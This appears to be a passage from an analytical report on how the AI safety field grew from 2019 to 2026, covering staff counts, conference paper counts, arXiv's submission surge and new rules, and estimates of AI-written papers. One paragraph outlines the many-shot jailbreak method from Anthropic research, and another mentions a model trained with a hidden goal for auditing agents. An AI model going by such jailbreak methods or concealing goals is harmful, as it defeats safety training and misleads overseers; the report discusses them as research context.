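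The total still shows that several hundred people worked on AI governance, policy and advocacy in 2025. The speed-up from 2023 also seems real, since organisations that started in 2023 or 2024 account for 184 of the 489 FTEs. Google Scholar profiles show growth too. McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged themselves "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though a tag is easy to add and doesn't measure working hours.

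### Where the new people came from

New organisations account for much of the growth. Of the 604 active technical FTEs, 243 (40%) work at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The biggest is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and has 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs on McAleese's lists. The European AI Office has 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10, all non-technical. These three government bodies had no staff before 2023 and now make up about an eighth of his total.

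Training fellowships supplied many of the recruits. MATS took 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, its largest group so far, and now runs three fellowships a year instead of two. Pivotal, a smaller programme, has 129 alumni from seven cohorts. AI companies now train outsiders as well. Anthropic has a fellows programme, and OpenAI scheduled a pilot for September 2026 to February 2027.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, expected about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others across all programmes in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field, but the field would not necessarily triple, because fellowships are short. A full-time fellow on a three-month programme adds a quarter of an FTE over the year, so 2,000 of them would add about 500 FTEs, and only while the programmes last. Some people also do more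 than one fellowship, as about a fifth of 647 alumni from nine programmes had.

The field has plenty of applicants. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers it placed in work was growing only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd thinks the main constraints are training programmes and people willing to found organisations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, because he runs a training programme that he founded.

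A headcount includes all these recruits equally, but people disagree about whether they all do AI safety research in the narrow sense. In the comments on Kidd's post, one critic claimed that half of recent MATS fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought this was "sadly somewhat true" but that most fellows were very concerned about the risk. Kidd answered that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. These claims are compatible, because a programme can select better engineers who have thought less about why the work matters.

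Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the largest funder of AI safety research and probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money. By 2026 a few dozen grantmakers were giving out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some good proposals went unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had tripled in a year and was still understaffed. Some new organisations raise money from investors instead. Kidd lists six venture-backed AI security startups that launched in 2025, though investors will mostly back work that customers might pay for.

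It is hard to say how many of these people would have joined anyway. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific project, such as a course or fellowship, as one of the main reasons they chose it. 80,000 Hours cites this as evidence that the projects work. But it runs such projects, and the survey could not include people the projects had put off. ChatGPT's success alone probably persuaded a good number of people to join.

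### Growth compared with the AI companies

AI companies have been hiring faster than AI safety organisations, though nobody has a good figure for the difference. A reader of McAleese's post estimated that capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety. The reader based this estimate on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, the more than tripling of Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling in the number of machine-learning papers per year roughly every two years.

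The range probably comes from tripling in four years, which is growth of 32% a year, and doubling every two years, which is 41%. OpenAI's tenfold increase is 78% a year, far above that range. None of these numbers measures capabilities researchers directly, because company headcounts include lawyers, salespeople and safety teams, and the paper count covers all of machine learning.

Kidd says the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year after 2022, but does not specify whether he means staff, revenue or something else. The figure looks too high for staff, since even doubling every year would mean a sixteenfold increase in four years, well above OpenAI's staff growth.

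The gap also depends on which safety figure is used. McAleese's two technical counts, 300 and 600, imply growth of 26% a year, and steady growth from one FTE implies more. The difference between 30% and 26% is small enough that an error in either number could easily explain it. The case for a real gap rests mostly on OpenAI and on 80,000 Hours, which also judges that the AI industry is outgrowing the safety field in both staff and funding. The number of safety papers has also grown faster than the number of safety staff.

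### Since September 2025

Nobody seems to have published a full count since McAleese's. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred at most. She based this on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, so it is little help in estimating the numbers at universities, governments or non-profits.

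If McAleese's 1,100 grew by 20 to 30% over the following year, the same kinds of organisations would have had between 1,300 and 1,450 FTEs by September 2026. University researchers and the other people he missed could easily bring the total above 2,000. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident", based on his knowledge of the organisations, that the number working on misalignment alone is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. 80,000 Hours has also commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster with a strong track record, but Todd says they are still unpublished.

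## 2019 to 2026: how many AI safety papers appear

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical AI safety staff roughly doubled, by McAleese's counts. Over the same period, the number of safety papers at the biggest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 48 to 744, according to the LessWrong survey, which defines safety narrowly. Counts that use a broad definition reach tens of thousands of papers but grow more slowly.

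### The conference counts

The LessWrong survey covers all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers in much the same way as in Silva's study, and then to put each safety paper into one of 17 subfields. Silva's study covers ten venues from 2020 to 2025: the same three conferences, a fourth on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics.

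| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | All accepted papers, three conferences | Safety share | Safety papers, Silva's ten venues | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | | |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | | |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | | |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
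| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | | |

Silva's totals leave 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 together.

The survey's count grew more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026, but the 2019 count was only nine papers, so a few misclassified papers would change that growth rate a lot. From 2020 to 2025 the count grew 29-fold, partly because the conferences accepted 3.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If safety papers had kept their 2020 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 87 in 2025 instead of 744.

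The 2026 figure understates the latest growth because NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, had not yet taken place. By Silva's count, ICLR and ICML together accepted 7,033 papers in 2025. They accepted 11,979 in 2026, an increase of 70%. The survey found similar shares of safety papers at all three conferences. If ICLR and ICML matched the average of 6.1% in 2025, they accepted about 430 safety papers that year, less than half of their 999 in 2026.

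In both studies, the sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers grew 3.7-fold in the survey and 3.6-fold in Silva's data. Most of the papers accepted in 2024 were written in 2023 or early 2024, so they came from the first full round of research after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The agreement between the two studies is only somewhat reassuring, because they share sources and methods. The three conferences supply 59% of Silva's papers, and both studies start from the same number of accepted papers at those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both also use the same four classes and models from the same company, DeepSeek, so an error that its models make consistently would affect both. Silva's check with another company's model is better evidence. The two models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89, on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics or drop it.

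Silva's growth rate also depends on the second stage of the method, which removed papers where safety was only a side note. Silva reports that this lowers the share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points every year and concludes that the trend is not an artefact of the first stage. The share still rises without the second stage, but much less steeply. Adding 1.5 points back to both years changes the rise from thirteenfold (0.5% to 6.4%) to fourfold (about 2% to about 8%). The number of papers would then have doubled about every 17 months instead of every 11 or 12.

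The 2024 jump occurred only in safety research in the narrow sense. Papers on responsible AI, a label that overlaps with the broad sense, rose only 28.8% at leading AI conferences that year, from 992 to 1,278, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). In Silva's data, ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout. Safety papers overtook them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

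### What the conference papers study

Interpretability is the largest subfield in both studies, with 28% of the safety papers in the survey and 35% in Silva's. In the survey, the next largest are alignment training (457 papers), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). These six subfields make up 89% of the survey's safety papers.

Few papers deal directly with the catastrophes that the field warns about. Silva counts 28 on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, or 1.3% of safety papers. The survey has 101 papers in the same four subfields, or 4.3%, perhaps partly because it includes 2026. It may also overstate the share of papers that bear on severe risks, because it does not score papers for that. Its makers found that language models are bad at judging whether a paper bears on severe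 risks and that even people can disagree.

Silva also finds that the focus of safety papers shifted from understanding models (56% of papers in 2020) to attacking, defending, constraining or testing them (about 60% by 2025). The share on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The number of these papers changed little, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, although Silva writes that the topic "almost disappeared". Interpretability researchers now have more than 400 conference papers a year to read, up from 19.

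The two studies disagree about the early years. In the survey, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva counts attacks on narrow image models as reliability research, which may explain the disagreement. There were also so few papers that moving a handful from one class to another would change the order.

### ETO's broad count

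ETO, which counts safety research in the broad sense, has published three sets of figures for overlapping periods. The first appeared in *The state of global AI safety research* in 2024, the second in a 2025 update, and the third in the current Almanac.

| Period | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018 to 2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 2% |
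| 2019 to 2024 | about 56,000 | | about 3% |

The last row is an estimate from country figures. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. China's 6,772 articles are 12% of the total, which implies nearly the same number. ETO's figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles over the same years, so safety articles make up about 3% of them.

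Semafor covered the first count in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, noting that the researchers had chosen the broader definition. Thirty thousand articles is a small share of AI research, but it is far more than anyone could read.

The rise from 2% to 3% may be partly real. Nine countries are in the top ten for both safety research and AI research as a whole, and in all nine, safety research grew faster between 2019 and 2024. The number of American safety articles grew 66%, compared with 35% for all American AI articles. The figures for China are 365% and 119%, and for India 1,481% and 212%.

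But ETO has also revised its data. In the 2025 figures, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The current Almanac has only 11,829, although it replaces 2018 with 2024, a year with much more research. A change in American output cannot explain the lower count. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. Either could have changed the numbers, so it is safer to measure growth within one edition, where a 312% increase over five years means that output doubled about every 2.4 years.

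### From 585 papers to 56,000

For 2019 to 2024, the LessWrong survey counts 585 safety papers and ETO counts about 56,000, nearly a hundred times as many. Their different definitions can explain only part of the gap, because the three conferences accepted just 31,566 papers of any kind in those years.

A broader definition would still raise the conference count a lot. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 safety and ethics papers among the 102,329 at their 12 venues, or 6.3%. At that rate, the three conferences would have had about 2,000 such papers between 2019 and 2024. Silva looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers in the ten-venue data and found 1,882 that they had labelled as safety. Of these, only 27% were safety papers under the narrower definition, while 31% were reliability research, 10% were ethics, and 32% were general machine learning. The last group included papers that use safety vocabulary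 in another sense, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning.

Counting papers beyond the conferences, while keeping the narrower definition, also gives a few thousand papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, mostly from arXiv. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to pick out and read those clearly about AI safety. The database favours the topics of the first 350 papers and has gaps in 2020 and 2021. It still has about three times as many papers as the 1,320 the survey found at the three conferences from 2020 to 2025, although it also includes some from 2026.

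ETO uses a broader definition and covers more sources, so its count includes many broad-sense papers from journals, smaller conferences and preprints. Much of this work is probably about making particular products reliable. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in the ETO data, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. A researcher would learn little from the 56,000 about how much alignment work came out last year, or from the 585 about work on the reliability of medical software.

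Databases can also miss the companies that matter most to AI safety in the narrow sense. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites. As a result, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in it. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including research blog posts, from the companies' sites.

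Their count covers only generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, they classified 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Their definition is broad and includes policy research and studies of products already in use.

Strauss and colleagues count 1,178 safety papers in a total of 9,439 generative-AI papers, a share of 12.5%. But that total is the sum of the 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers in their table, plus the 1,178 safety papers. If the university and company figures already include the safety papers, as the table's labels suggest, the total counts them twice and the share is 14.3%. Either share is several times ETO's 3%, mainly because the total leaves out most AI research and everyone outside 11 leading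 institutions.

### Why papers outgrew staff

| What is counted | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, McAleese's counts | 2022 to 2025 | 2-fold | 3 years |
| Narrow-sense papers, three conferences | 2022 to 2025 | 15.5-fold | 9 months |
| Narrow-sense papers, Silva's ten venues | 2020 to 2025 | 38-fold | 11 to 12 months |
| Broad-sense articles, ETO | 2018 to 2023 | 4.1-fold | 2.4 years |

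Dividing the survey's papers by McAleese's count of technical staff gives 0.16 papers per person in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025. Most of the new papers probably come from people whom the staff count leaves out, since safety researchers are unlikely to have become almost eight times as productive in three years.

The affiliations on the papers support this. The survey searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check every match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to at least one of them. By 2026 the share had fallen to 16% (150 of 954), or about 17% after correcting for missed affiliations. The yearly count grew by 945 papers over that period, and papers with no known tie account for 800 of the increase.

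The survey understates the fall in the share of papers with a tie by calling it "slightly shrinking". About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years have a tie, including 150 from 2026. The other 450 are around a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025, and the share in 2026 was about half that. Some of the fall could be an error, since a fixed list of organisations will miss new ones. However, a tie does not make someone part of the safety workforce. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, and many of the people it funds work at universities that McAleese did not count.

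Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics papers, only 4,564 (22%) had written more than one of them. Many of the others are probably students or one-time collaborators, and some had only recently started. With contributors like these, a field with a few hundred specialists can produce thousands of papers without hiring anybody.

Some of the new authors are in countries that the staff count barely covers, such as China. In ETO's broad data, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third among all organisations by number of safety articles. In the same data, Chinese output grew more than five times as fast as American output between 2019 and 2024.

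*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* argues that there are so many papers mainly because academics want citations and good jobs, and that the majority are not substantive. It adds that language models offer so many interesting problems that there is always another novel paper to write. This is the impression of a former quantitative trader who had spent about a month learning the field, and nobody has tested it. If correct, it would explain why papers can multiply without safety organisations hiring, though a paper written to advance a career can still be useful.

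Relabelling probably explains another part of the growth, especially in 2024. Under Silva's rules, a university group that had studied attacks on image classifiers for years would enter the safety count by switching to chatbots, even if its methods and reasons stayed the same. Papers on attacking, defending, constraining or testing models grew from about six in 2020 to about 770 in 2025, about 60% of all the growth in Silva's data. Some of this work was new, because chatbots created problems that image classifiers never had. If relabelling were the main cause, reliability research should have lost a similar share of the conference papers over the same years.

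The number of articles about language models also rose between 2019 and 2024, by 886% or almost tenfold, according to ETO. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 41-fold over the same years, or 14-fold if the count starts in 2020. So safety research grew faster than research on language models, but the growth in language model research may explain a good deal of the growth in safety research.

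Classifier drift is harder to assess. Both conference studies applied one model and one set of definitions to every year, so the standard did not change. But the definitions date from 2026, and recent abstracts are more likely to match their vocabulary. The model might classify a 2019 paper on how to specify a robot's goals as ordinary reinforcement learning. Riedel and Deibel counted 92 formal technical papers for 2019, about ten times the survey's nine. Workshops and preprints probably account for most of that difference, but if the model also missed some older papers, the growth looks steeper than it was.

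Some of the growth in ETO's count may come from its method. ETO mentions publication year as one of the clues that the rules behind its classifier could use, and a rule could have made recent papers more likely to be classified as safety research. ETO does not explain how much weight the year had, so the size of any effect is unknown.

There is least evidence for higher output per person, at least within the safety organisations. Papers linked to them rose 30-fold, from five in 2019 to 150 in 2026. At the annual growth rates of 21% to 37% in McAleese's data, technical staff would have grown four- to ninefold over the same period. Papers grew faster than staff on these figures, but the base is only five papers, and the organisations used to publish mostly on forums and their own websites. A team that starts submitting to ICML adds to the conference count even if it writes no more than before.

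Training programmes also produce papers without adding much to the staff count, because their fellows stay for only a few months while each paper counts in full. MATS led 48 of the survey's papers, more than any other organisation.

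## 2016 to 2026: the growth of AI research as a whole and of papers written with AI

Safety researchers have to follow other AI research as well as safety papers. A safety result usually concerns AI systems of a certain kind, trained in a certain way, and the companies that build them keep changing both. A defence that works on one year's models can fail on the next year's because of an advance unrelated to safety.

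This happened when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about as much as a long essay, and a year later some held several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic filled one long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful requests, then added a new harmful request at the end. The attack failed with five such conversations but worked consistently with 256, far too many for the older windows. The usual kinds of safety training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Earlier tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests were therefore no longer enough, and anyone relying on them had to know about long context windows to see this.

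### How much AI research there is

ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles published between 2017 and 2022, an average of 200,000 a year. Yearly output rose 121% over the period, doubling about every 4.4 years. ETO's later figures for 2019 to 2024 average just over 300,000 a year, though revisions to its data may explain part of the difference.

Most of these articles are irrelevant to any given safety researcher. About 400,000 of the 1.2 million covered computer vision and 185,000 covered robotics. Someone who studies language models could skip nearly all of those and still have 135,000 articles on natural language processing to read, or about 22,500 a year. These figures end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

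Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives yearly figures up to 2024, but its world totals are probably too high. They are based on country figures from CSET, which count an article once for every country its authors work in, so a paper by one author in Beijing and one in Boston would count twice. Like the Almanac, the series covers only English titles and abstracts, which lowers the totals.

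The biggest conferences have grown at nearly the same pace as the literature. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At that rate, submissions double every 4.2 years.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.5% of submissions. It lists 21,921 technical reviewers for that year, about one per submission, so each had to write about four reviews if every paper got four. The 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, had about 11 papers each. In *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, the organisers Koniusz, Chen and colleagues write that many authors have had late or low-quality reviews, and that such problems threaten the conference's long-term future.

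### The surge on arXiv

Submissions to arXiv grew slowly for years and then very quickly. The figures for 2016, 2024 and 2026 come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its newest rule. The 2025 figure comes from a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the row above |
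|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

The rise was still speeding up in 2026. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. September's total was 40% above the average for the previous eight months.

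Only part of this is AI research, since arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and several other subjects, but AI research has grown fastest. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rule, and The Insider (2026) both report that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which is very unlikely. If even a third of the submissions in September 2024 had been in computer science, a sixfold rise would have brought that third to about 41,100, more than arXiv received in all subjects two years later. Avasthi adds that the other categories doubled, but they must have grown slightly less than that, because the total including cs.AI grew only 1.96-fold.

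A sixfold rise in two years means doubling about every nine months. Anyone who still finds papers by scanning the category's new titles has six times as many to scan as in 2024.

Growth in other fields can be easy to overestimate. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) counted 1,137 arXiv papers in theoretical high-energy physics for January 2026, up from 659 a year before. A reader then pointed out that the count might have used the date of each paper's latest revision, which would make an old paper with a small correction look new. By original submission date, the number rose from 544 to 617, or 13%.

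### How AI tools raise the volume

If arXiv had kept growing after September 2024 at its earlier rate, it would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more. The growing popularity of AI as a subject probably explains some of the extra papers, but AI tools are the most likely main cause.

The most obvious effect is that papers take less work to write. Researchers use language models to write code, work through large datasets and design parts of experiments, as Gault reports, and some also have them write the paper. arXiv permits this if the authors disclose it and the work meets its standards, but it reports an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in salami papers, which split one study into several articles. Researchers used to have to write a new introduction and review of earlier work for each article. A language model can now write both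 in minutes, so researchers who want a longer publication list have less reason to keep a study in one paper.

Automation also speeds up the research itself. Avasthi writes that a scientist with AI tools, laboratory robots or agents that run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Papers produced this way may be good, but they add as much to the amount there is to read as bad ones.

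AI tools also now let people with no advanced training solve hard mathematical problems and post the solutions on arXiv, according to RMF24. Some of the solutions are correct but so badly explained that mathematicians learn little from them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complains that AI is sometimes very poor at helping people understand. He also says it has become impossible to look through all the new papers each day without AI tools that pick out the best.

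Even a worthless paper takes up a moderator's time. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who was one of arXiv's editorial leaders until his death in the summer of 2026, gave the example of a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of them empty. Anyone could reject it at a glance, but Xataka points out that someone still has to look at it. Between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate arXiv, so September's submissions came to about 135 to 270 per moderator.

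### How much AI writes, and how anyone can tell

The best-known estimates of AI writing in science don't judge individual papers. Weixin Liang and colleagues developed a method that estimates the share of AI text in a large collection. They measure how often certain words appear in text from before ChatGPT and in text that they have had a language model write, and then find the mixture of the two that best matches the new collection:

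P(x) = (1 − α) P_H(x) + α P_A(x)

P(x) is how often a word x appears in the new collection, P_H(x) and P_A(x) are its frequencies in human and AI text, and α is the share of AI text. For example, if "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences, and 3% of the sentences in a new batch of reviews, α is 20%. The real method combines many words, which makes the estimate much steadier.

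*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at several AI conferences, including ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023. A later study in *Nature Human Behaviour* found signs of such changes in nearly a quarter of computer science abstracts by September 2024, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

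α doesn't measure how much of the literature is junk, because an author who has a chatbot correct the English in a careful paper adds as much to α as one who has it invent the whole paper. People also pick up words that chatbots use often, which would raise the estimate, and newer models may write differently from the ones that produced the comparison text. The figure for abstracts is from before arXiv's submissions doubled.

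Other detectors judge one document at a time. Pangram ran its own detector of this kind on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed about 21% of them as entirely AI-generated, according to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (*Nature*, 2025). That is a stricter category than Liang's, so the increase since 2024 is probably larger than the two figures suggest. But Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits commercially from a dramatic result.

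Mistakes in detecting AI writing matter more when one person is being judged. MEXC notes that AI detectors often flag human writing. If people had written every paper arXiv received in September, a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written papers would have flagged about 400 of them. Human judges aren't reliable either. In one study the article cites, researchers missed a third of the medical abstracts that ChatGPT had written. Asking authors doesn't help much, since fewer than a quarter of those submitting to the American Association for Cancer Research disclosed their use of AI, even though they were required to.

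### arXiv's rules from October 2025 to May 2026

arXiv's first big restriction fell on computer science. On 31 October 2025 it announced that it would take review articles and position papers in that category only if they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference. Review at a workshop does not count. arXiv was getting hundreds of AI-assisted surveys a month, and its moderators described them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". It had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators used to make exceptions for established researchers and scientific societies.

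Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that young people and those without much computing power write a disproportionate share of such papers. The rule also creates a particular problem for AI safety, because a paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which mostly sets out problems for others to work on, might now have to pass peer review before arXiv would take it. arXiv was right that it couldn't sort hundreds of bad surveys a month from the good ones, but the rule delays the good ones too. Surveys help researchers keep up with work they have no time to read, and months of review can leave a survey of a fast-moving subject out of date before it appears.

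Since January 2026, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an existing author, as Gault explains. Before then, an academic email address was enough to qualify. The new rule is a bigger obstacle for someone who has just moved into the field and knows nobody than for a student whose supervisor posts on arXiv.

On 14 May, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on arXiv's moderation team, announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output that they clearly haven't checked (Maruccia, 2026). Leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as an offer to make changes, can trigger a ban. Moderators have to verify the evidence, and the author can appeal before the ban becomes final.

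arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", for example citations of papers that do not exist. He also described a milder route back than Maruccia does. In Maruccia's account, every banned author must first publish somewhere with peer review. According to Sigurðsson, arXiv asks this only in some cases, and usually lifts the condition after three such papers.

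Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Requiring such clear proof protects honest authors from faulty detectors, but means the rule mainly catches careless people. Someone who checks the references and deletes the chatbot's remarks can still submit a paper that lacks substance and run little risk of a ban. arXiv runs an algorithm to detect suspect papers, but Sigurðsson says such tools soon become outdated because AI models improve and authors adapt.

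The NeurIPS position paper track went further than arXiv, requiring papers to be substantially human-written and limiting AI to copy-editing and similar small changes. In June the track's chairs explained the rule and called AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review (NeurIPS, 2026).

### The limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, whatever the subject. It has also limited each person to three papers under consideration at once since 2024, according to The Insider. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators still have to look at them, but papers that the author withdraws before they go online do not. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it.

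The argument for the cap is mainly about fairness. Dietterich, who also chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers for days or weeks. Boboris reports that September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. She writes that before AI, practical limits kept most people from producing papers too quickly, so moderators could restrict the few who went far beyond those limits. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

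Some supporters of the cap would like people to publish less anyway. Cutts (2026), for example, defends it in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*.

Avasthi makes the fullest case against the cap, in a post that she says Claude organised from her complaints and she then revised. She argues that if a small group causes the problem, arXiv should restrict that group. A limit for everyone also catches a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. A paper mill, a business that produces fake research for sale, can rotate the names it submits under. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) similarly expects big collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors upload their papers.

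She also objects to the idea that a paper must be polished before it goes online. A negative result or a single figure with its data can help another laboratory months before the full article is ready, and AI will let honest scientists produce many more of both. She would handle papers faster if they came with data, code and a record of what the AI did, and would use software to check whether the statistics can be reproduced from the data.

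The cap is indiscriminate and easy to evade, as Avasthi says. But to restrict only the worst offenders, moderators would have to identify them, and arXiv is short of moderators' time. Her checks might work better, but arXiv would have to build them first. The cap seems to restrict most safety researchers very little, since it allows two papers a month, or 24 a year, and doesn't count papers that a co-author uploads. It is most likely to affect people who upload several papers just before a conference deadline.

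arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by about 3.5% a month on average over the previous year, so October was roughly in line with the trend.

If everyone kept to the limit, October's papers came from at least 21,000 accounts. Either heavy submitters spread their papers among co-authors, or they had never supplied much of the total. The second explanation fits Dietterich's complaint about moderators' time, because a few hundred people could waste a lot of it while adding little to a total of 40,000. So the cap could be working as intended even though submissions are still rising. One month is very little data, and figures on support tickets and delays would be a better test.

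### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems can also do some safety research. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic described agents that examine a model for hidden flaws. In one test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal. An agent working alone identified the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. These agents are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

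Work like this can grow very quickly without adding much to the number of papers. A company can run the same agent on every new version of a model, and each run produces a report that somebody might need to read. Researchers might summarise a thousand of these reports in one paper, or keep them inside the company. Paper counts would then understate how much there is to know.

Checking the results may be the harder problem. In mathematics, a program can verify each step of a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language, although this still requires trust in the tools and the people using them (RMF24). Audits of AI models have no equivalent check. An agent that finds a planted flaw 42% of the time may have missed one when it reports finding nothing, so a person still has to work out whether the model has a flaw.

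## How much of the literature one researcher can still know

The number of hours a researcher has for reading papers each year does not grow with the literature. Someone who reads for ten hours a week, 48 weeks a year, has 480 hours. That is enough for 160 papers at three hours each, which is long enough to follow the method and look for weaknesses, or 960 papers at half an hour each, which is long enough to get the main claims and results.

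| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Hours needed at three hours each | Hours needed at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 303 | 51 |
| 2024 | 370 | 1,110 | 185 |
| 2025 | 744 | 2,232 | 372 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 2,997 | 500 |

In 2024, there were for the first time too many papers for a researcher to spend three hours on each within the time budgeted for reading. In 2026, there were too many to spend even half an hour on each, before NeurIPS had added any. Reading six times as fast therefore delayed reaching the limit by only two years.

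These counts omit preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, so anyone trying to follow all narrow-sense research would have reached the limit earlier. Riedel and Deibel's 161 technical items for 2020, which include blog posts, would take 483 hours to read at three hours each, though many posts are quicker to read than papers. That year's conference papers would take 78 hours. In 2019 the conferences accepted nine safety papers, or 27 hours of reading. Yet in April of that year Shah, who was spending about 15 hours a week on his newsletter, wrote that he would not be able to keep up with everything he wanted to cover.

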